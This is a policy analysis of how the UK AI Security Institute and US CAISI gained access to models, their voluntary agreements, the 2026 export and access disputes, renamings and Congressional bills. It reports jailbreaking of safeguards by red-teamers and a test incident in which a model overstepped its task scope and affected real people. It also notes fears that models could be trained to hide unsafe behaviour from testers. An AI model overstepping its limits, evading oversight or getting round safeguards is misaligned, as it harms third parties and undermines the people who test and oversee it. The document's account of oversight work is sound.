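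More money will not automatically bring more specialists. In the same Budget, Healey gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both bodies will probably need some of the same people as UK AISI.

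## Gaining access to unreleased models without legal powers

UK AISI tests models from the leading AI companies before their release, although no British law requires the companies to give it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The arrangement began with a promise three companies made before the institute existed.

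### "Early or priority access"

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak at Downing Street on 24 May 2023 and agreed to let British officials test their models before release. According to TIME, no other government had reached such an agreement with them. In a joint statement that day, they and Sunak mentioned voluntary actions the companies were considering to manage risks (The Star, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, 2023). Sunak announced the access itself at London Tech Week on 12 June, saying the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

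Officials had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but had not settled the technical details. "Early" access means getting a model before the public does, but "priority" access could mean only being first in line on launch day, and the "or" let the company choose which to provide. The phrase also did not specify a number of days or which models it covered.

A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what kind of access Britain would get. There were three main possibilities:

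- The companies could hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Testers could then examine its inner workings as well as its answers.
- They could install a model on secure government computers, where testers could ask about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets.
- They could give testers a link to a model on the company's own computers. This was the easiest option, but it would let the company watch the tests.

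The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. It soon became clear that the planned tests would work through a chat interface, so the government dropped the request. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

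By then Sunak had already announced the deal, so a collapse in the talks would have embarrassed him more than the companies, which could simply offer less. London Tech Week, like the Bletchley summit, was a fixed date on which a prime minister wanted something to announce. The summit does not explain his weak position, because it was still almost five months away.

Some researchers feared that a company watching the tests could learn the questions and train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers or to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models.

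Testers avoided the ban on classified material by using harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This method works well for testing general laboratory skill but is less useful for finding out whether a model knows a particular secret.

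Irving did not rule out asking for weights again. He told TIME that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, and that the institute would ask "more intensely" if it needed deeper access. In January 2025, the institute did not have the infrastructure or the right experts to examine weights anyway.

### From access to report

In a voluntary system, a company chooses which model to offer testers, in which version and from what date. Testers need the version the company plans to sell to check whether users can get round its safeguards. They also need a version with the safeguards switched off to find out what malicious users could do with the model, because testers learn little about its abilities when it refuses a task.

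A tester who gets a model without safeguards also takes on part of the developer's job of containing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test without safeguards in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connection on, as was their normal practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and has since changed its practice on internet access.

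In its review of its first year, the AI Security Institute described three methods:

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick picture of its abilities.
- In red-teaming, specialists attack the model or work through a realistic scenario with it.
- Uplift studies resemble medical trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether those with AI help do better.

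The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, shows how red-teaming works. Testers asked a model how to make a lethal mixture at home, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send thousands of questions and prompts until the model produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

The testers share such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Other parts of government may also use the results. A minister told the House of Lords that, after testing Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, UK AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The public sees only some of the findings.

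The company then decides whether to fix a weakness, delay the release or go ahead anyway. In the same debate, on 16 June 2026, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of both models before their launch, including a way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the models regardless. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had given advice and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

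Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) offered a reasonable defence, arguing that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. A weakness found in testing need not be a reason to hold back a model, but under a voluntary arrangement the company selling the model decides how much weakness is too much.

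Companies also gain from being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the institute's work in the documents they published with new models in 2024. These mentions give the institute a little influence, because journalists may notice when a company stops taking part. They may also lead customers to mistake a test for an endorsement, which the institute says it never gives.

### The release date as a deadline

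Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the final one. If they wait for the final version, they may have only days to test it, and the company will have little time to fix what they find. A company can also release a model earlier than planned without asking the institute.

The few publicly available figures measure different things. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), on the work on Fable 5. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are Anthropic's release date and the publication date listed by AISI.

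| Model | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 2024 | 28 days after release | When the British and American institutes published their joint report |
| A new ChatGPT model, 2026 | About six hours | How long UK AISI took to get hacking tips out of it |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A few hours | How long UK AISI took to get harmful answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Two more days | How long it took to extend the method, so that it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps |
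| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | "Weeks" before launch | When UK AISI, the US government and others tested the safeguards |

A few hours were enough to show that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. A short deadline matters more when testers find nothing, because finding nothing is already weak evidence that a model is safe, and it is weaker still when testers had little time. Two people with knowledge of an early test told TIME that UK AISI had found no significant new risks in Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers had.

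The deadline probably also affects which methods the institute chooses. Benchmarks run quickly, and a red team can start immediately, but an uplift study needs volunteers and time for them to do the work. Such studies are easier to run on models already on sale, which the institute also tests regularly. By November 2024 it had built sets of tests that it could run on several models at the same time, which is the best way for an institute to prepare for a deadline it does not control.

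A government can also ask for access to models a fixed period before their release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the American government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Later that month OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet.

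### Bletchley and the American agreements

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, governments and companies reached an understanding about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Inflection AI and the French company Mistral joined the three companies that had met Sunak in May.

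The UK government (2023) announced this as a "ground-breaking plan". It said governments now had a role in making sure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. Ministers told Parliament that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Nobody had defined "appropriate", and the companies accepted no minimum testing period or duty to act on a bad result.

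It is unclear how many of the companies had agreed to let UK AISI test their models. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted seven, fewer than the ten named in the statement. Some of the ten may have supported independent testing in principle without offering their models to UK AISI.

The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint research and access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan.

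| Arrangement | Companies | What they agreed to | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing Street, May–June 2023 | 3 | "Early or priority access" for Britain | Kind of access, timing and models |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 10 | Support for "appropriate" independent testing | Who tests, for how long, and what follows |
| United States, August 2024 | 2 | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint research | What a company must do about a bad result |
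| United States, May 2026 | 5 | Tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research | What a company must do about a bad result |

The later agreements are more specific about the work but are still voluntary. The renegotiation shows that a new government can reopen such terms without going to a legislature. This can help an institute as well as hurt it, and CAISI ended up having agreements with five companies instead of two.

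American officials also have more influence over these companies than British officials do, because the companies are subject to American law. In 2026 the US government used that influence to limit foreign access to models.

### The June export order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it was ordered to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

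The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, but it thought the method was narrow and exposed only minor, known software flaws. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

On the day of the launch, Davies had written publicly that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether this contributed to the order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon alarmed the Commerce Department. Even so, the episode may make companies more nervous about outside testers, because a published weakness could now lead a government to withdraw a product.

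UK AISI had finished testing both models before the launch, so the order did not prevent those tests. As worded, however, it would have stopped British officials from testing the models further. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

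OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that, by mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House called the government's approach volatile and argued that it was undermining AI safety and governance around the world.

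### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. This was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had launched three more models two days before Politico's report, including Claude Opus 5.5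 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But earlier that month, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). American officials may have already finished with Astra by then. If not, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

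The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and companies could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. The newspaper credited the change to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Reuters repeated the Telegraph's report but got no immediate reply from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

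Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption may have been longer. If UK AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 until the reversal, it waited about 40 days for that model.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more such losses of access. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The quick reversal is some evidence against him, since Britain evidently had enough influence to get access restored. But Britain did this by asking, and a company might refuse a future minister's request.

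Legal powers don't guarantee quick access either. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no such power, needed months of talks before it could test Mythos 5.

### Whether Britain could have got more in 2023

Voluntary access was probably all Britain could get by November 2023. Ministers had decided in March not to legislate early. Even if they had changed their minds in June, Parliament was unlikely to pass a law in five months, and there were no agreed tests for a law to require. Most of the companies were American, so Britain's main threat would have been to keep their products out of a fairly small market. No other government had compulsory access at the time, not even the American government under President Biden's executive order.

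The voluntary promise also worked for some time. By January 2025, UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Anthropic appears to have kept giving it access until Mythos 5.1, more than three years after the Downing Street meeting.

The opposing argument is that Britain would never again have so much leverage. The companies' leaders had just warned publicly about extinction, and they wanted a say in future rules and valued a seat at Bletchley. At the summit, both industry and its critics praised the testing plan. Chris Meserole, who ran the companies' Frontier Model Forum, said Sunak deserved "enormous credit", and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the commitments while warning about a few companies' growing power (Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023)). Given this support, a company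 would have found it awkward to refuse a more precise request.

This argument is stronger for smaller requests that needed no law. Britain could have asked for a minimum number of testing days, a version of the model without safeguards, a written reply to each serious finding, and a public notice whenever a company skipped a test. The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, made nine months later when no summit was near, suggest that companies would put at least some terms in writing. The argument is weak for legal powers or model weights. The companies had rejected the request for weights outright, and the institute could not have made much use of them.

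Sunak had also weakened his bargaining position before the summit. He announced the companies' promise in June, before officials had agreed what it meant, and six days before the summit he said Britain would not rush to regulate. After that, a company had little reason to fear that a vague answer would lead to a law.

A more precise promise might have helped in an ordinary dispute over testing time, but it probably would not have prevented the interruption of September 2026, when the companies were responding to a request from their own government. Even under a British law, the companies would have had to choose between the two governments, and in June they had seen how quickly the American government could take a model off the market. To protect the institute from such an interruption, Britain would have needed a commitment from the American government as well as from the companies. The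 two governments signed a partnership on testing in April 2024, but it did not stop the White House from making its request.

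## How mandates changed after the first summits

Ministers in London and officials in Washington created their institutes without a legislative vote, and their successors changed them the same way. Since the start of 2025, the British institute has changed its name and moved to a different ministry. The American one has changed its name twice under a president who revoked the executive order behind most of its early work. The institutes' work, however, has often changed much less than their names.

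### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the team's remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had concentrated on security from the start.

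The founding paper supports them only in part.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | An area for early tests | A main concern |
| Loss of control | An area for early tests | A risk the government "cannot afford to ignore" |
| Strength of safeguards | An area for early tests | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Part of the work on effects on society | Not a focus; a matter for other teams in the department |
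| Manipulation | Part of the work on effects on society | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the examples | Named as risks; a new team for criminal misuse |

Kyle and Hogarth described the institute's practice more accurately than its original remit. Rishi Sunak had promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. In February 2024 the institute published early findings on AI's effects on society, including a case study of bias in language models. But the test results it published that May covered only cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, AI agents and safeguards. The institute had only partly kept Sunak's promise when the government withdrew it by renaming the institute.

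The table also doesn't show what the staff stopped doing. They kept testing safeguards, including on Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Some research on society also continued. In 2025, the institute's researchers helped run a large study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

The additions are easier to identify. The criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that threaten British citizens. The institute would also work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would take "a leading role" in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights. Kyle did not announce that any team would close.

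Kyle's remark that the work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" may have been aimed partly at the Trump administration, which associated some safety work with censorship. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain depended on American companies for access to models, so it had a reason to drop the word "safety", which annoyed the US government. But Kyle never gave this as a reason, and the institute's existing work on weapons and hacking would justify the new name by itself.

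### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said he would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, one that works at some distance from ministers.

By the following summer ministers were avoiding the subject of statutory powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give them to the AI Security Institute. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention the institute. In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, for the government, described the institute's research, repeated the point-of-use argument, and said the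 government was committed to preparing Britain for the changes AI would bring.

Neither minister said no, but neither repeated the promise. The argument about the point of use also does not answer the questioners. A regulator for medicine or finance can act once a hospital or bank uses an AI system, but it has no obvious way to examine a model before its developer releases it, which is when UK AISI most wants access.

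Ministers had practical reasons to wait. A bill giving the institute power to demand a model would have to define which models count, set a penalty for refusing and provide a court to hear appeals. Such a bill could have deterred the investment ministers were trying to attract. They gave a similar answer about existing regulators in June 2026, and that autumn the institute still had no legal power to demand a model.

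The lack of a statute made the next change easy. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the institute's department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office without changing the wording of its mission. The move may have increased the institute's influence, because the Cabinet Office is closer to the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It also showed that ministers can move the institute whenever they reorganise their departments.

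### The American institute under Trump

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute remained in place because Biden's order had never mentioned it. It kept its name for another four and a half months, during which its director left and NIST dismissed some of its newer staff.

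On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it inside NIST. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". The group had a reason to stress continuity because it wanted federal testing to survive, but the text of the new mandate largely supports its view. Lutnick made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, almost exactly the role that Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute.

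What Lutnick added was mostly about foreign competition. NIST lists these tasks on the centre's current page:

- assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- track how widely people adopt foreign systems;
- look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models;
- oppose foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, and work for American dominance of international standards.

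The assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 belongs to this part of the mandate. Discrimination and privacy, which the White House listed among its concerns in November 2023, no longer appear, and there is no duty to publish results. That omission matters more now because the Associated Press has reported that the centre stopped publishing its research, and no task on the page requires it to resume.

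### Classified tests and the NSA

In 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive part of testing to other agencies. He had planned to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A signing ceremony is a weaker deadline than a summit with foreign guests, and Trump could let it pass with few consequences.

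The final text, Executive Order 14409, appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Agencies build classified benchmarks of what models can do in cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and collects signals intelligence, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
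3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait much longer. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the order.

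NIST has a minor role under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other bodies. NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI, which at the time had testing agreements with five companies. Biden's 2024 memorandum called for it to work with the NSA on classified evaluations, but its current mandate gives it the lead only on unclassified ones.

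The NSA's involvement makes sense because it knows more about hacking than a standards agency does. Publishing the tests could help developers train models to pass them and show attackers which abilities to look for, but secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that no public criteria determine who can be a trusted partner. Liu suggested using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their staff can already work with secrets, and the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would fix much of the problem, but it would take up part of a window of at most 30 days.

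Trump's order set much shorter deadlines than Biden's. Biden had given NIST 270 days to write guidance on testing dangerous models, while Trump gave agencies 60 days to create both the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the due date as 1 August. The White House settled the framework that month, so the short deadline seems to have led to at least a working document roughly on time.

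The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws but provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for any to run it. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the window was too short.

### A voluntary review in practice

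The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The department used separate powers, so its action did not contradict the order, but it gave companies less reason to treat the government's requests as optional.

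OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that this formalised a practice of government approval for new models.

A licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal, so "formalised" goes a little too far. OpenAI had neither, and that may be worse for a company than an actual licensing system. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August about its "unpredictable oversight" and its opaque standards for judging whether a model threatened national security. One of them, Adam Schiff, later introduced a bill for a licensing system with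 a legal basis.

The White House needed no new law either when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back new models from UK AISI.

### The name "super intelligence"

The second American renaming had less substance than the first. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026, a date confirmed by a White House fact sheet, telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had proposed the change at the UN General Assembly a week earlier and then put two names to a vote on his social network. The winning name received about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

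Agencies had to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in existing rules, contracts or grants. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, so the meaning stayed the same. A president cannot rewrite a statute, so Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress to consider.

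By the next afternoon NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its six tasks are the ones Lutnick set in June 2025, with "AI" replaced by "SI". In most other fields "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human. The new name therefore makes the centre sound as if it now covers only hypothetical machines, but its remit still includes ordinary commercial models.

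A more substantial change followed in early October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and the public, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), so it overlaps with the centre's role as industry's main contact. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. That instruction has a more direct effect on how companies test their models than anything in CAISSI's mandate.

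### The tasks that survived

Several of the American institute's tasks lasted through a change of president and both changes of name:

- writing guidelines and best practices with the rest of NIST;
- helping industry to develop voluntary standards;
- testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers;
- examining whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks;
- working on tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies;
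- representing the United States abroad, though now with more emphasis on competition.

Trump had called for the repeal of Biden's order, and his officials disliked the word "safety", yet they kept most of what the institute did. This is partly evidence against the idea that a new government can easily redirect an institute set up in a hurry. The institute would count as a survivor in Lewis's statistics on American agencies.

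The institute's guidelines and voluntary standards may have survived partly because NIST hosts it. Congress had assigned NIST work on AI standards in a 2020 law, which Trump could not revoke, and these tasks fit within it. The reporting duty depended on Biden's order and ended on Trump's first day in office. But companies also objected least to the surviving tasks, since all of them are voluntary, and the Trump administration may have kept them for that reason alone. Because both explanations predict the same surviving tasks, we cannot tell from those tasks which is right.

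The list also doesn't show that the institute became less important, since an institute can keep nearly all its tasks on paper while others take over the decisions. In 2024 the institute was central to the government's plans for testing frontier models. By the end of 2026 the NSA director was deciding which models needed special treatment, the White House was asking companies to delay releases, and the new Force was setting deadlines for audits.

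### What a law would protect

A body that a minister or president creates can open within weeks because it doesn't need a legislative majority. Later changes don't need one either. Kyle renamed UK AISI and gave it a criminal misuse team in a single announcement, and Trump ended the reporting duty with one signature.

Setting up an institute quickly can benefit the institute itself. Models with serious hacking ability appeared in 2026, and a statute written in 2023 might have tied staff to tests that no longer mattered. Kyle's team on fraud and child abuse met a need the founders had not listed. If Parliament had fixed the remit in detail, he might have had to wait for a new act before creating the team.

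The EU's AI Office offers the best comparison, because its main powers come from a law. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the day the Office could enforce the rules on models, far too long for a government that wants to announce something in November. But the law was also harder to change than Biden's reporting duty, which Trump ended on his first day in office. The Commission needed seven months and the consent of Parliament and the member states just to postpone part of the law.

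However, a law protects some parts of an institution better than others. The EU's law did not guarantee the AI Office enough staff, and South Korea's does not require the science minister to run an institute at all. A hostile government can also cut a statutory body's staff and funding without repealing the law behind it. In the United States, Congress created CISA by law in 2018, yet roughly a third of its staff left during 2025.

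The statute that governs ARIA, Britain's research funding agency, is unusually strong because it bars ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. A short act of the same kind could guarantee UK AISI's existence and its right to publish while leaving ministers free to change the list of risks. A power to demand models would be a larger step, because Parliament would have to settle the questions about definitions and penalties that ministers have put off since 2023.

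### The bills in Congress

American legislators tried early to establish an AI safety body in law. On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024)). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended fifteen days later.

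By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
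| Stage | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Bill introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Approach to release | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block | Approval required for each advanced model | Binding safety standards and a power to block |
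| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats among its sponsors, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill covers the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). That could matter for accidents during internal tests, which some lawyers think the EU's law does not cover.

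According to Capitol Releases, the July version would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, let independent auditors check their work and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the four kinds of incident would count even if nobody was harmed, so companies would have to report some near misses. There would also be a public register of large developers.

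Such a system is vulnerable because auditors often depend on business from the companies they audit. The drafters asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. These reports could expose a conflict of interest before a serious accident did, although they would not stop the conflict itself.

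The July sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking. Republicans may have required uniform rules in return for their support. Terry Moe described this kind of bargaining, which Biden and Raimondo avoided in 2023 by acting alone.

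Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. If so, companies might benefit, because they would at least know what they had to prove and whom to ask.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would change CAISSI (still called CAISI in the draft) the most, turning it from an institute that has relied on companies' permission since 2023 into a regulator. The Act's three sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or sold them. CAISSI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban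 fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work.

The outline also includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened in the summer's break-ins.

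The emergency authority would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the act's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay can be defended because CAISSI has $10 million a year and too few people to place evaluators in every leading company, and somebody has to write the safety standards first. The EU set a date for its high-risk rules before the standards existed and had to move it. A shorter deadline would help only if Congress also provided the staff and money to meet it.

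All three proposals will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, because the current one ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Any of these bills would put legal limits on decisions that his officials now make at their own discretion.

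## What the institutes have delivered and who checks them

UK AISI published its first results from tests of leading models on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The American institute followed six months later with a joint report with UK AISI. Britain appears to have been much faster, but the size of its lead depends on the starting date used for the comparison.

### How long each body took

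The table shows how many months after a government's first public commitment it reached each of four milestones. Most dates for British and American tests come from the AI Security Institute's list of its posts. "At most" means that the milestone may have come earlier.

| Body and starting date | First named leader | First agreement with a developer | First test | First published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
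| UK, from the Taskforce, March 2023 | 3 | 2 | At most 11 | 14 |
| UK, from the institute, October 2023 | Already in post | Already in place | At most 3 | 7 |
| United States, November 2023 | 3 | 10 | At most 12 | 13 |
| EU, January 2024 | 4 | 18 | At most 18 | At most 18 |
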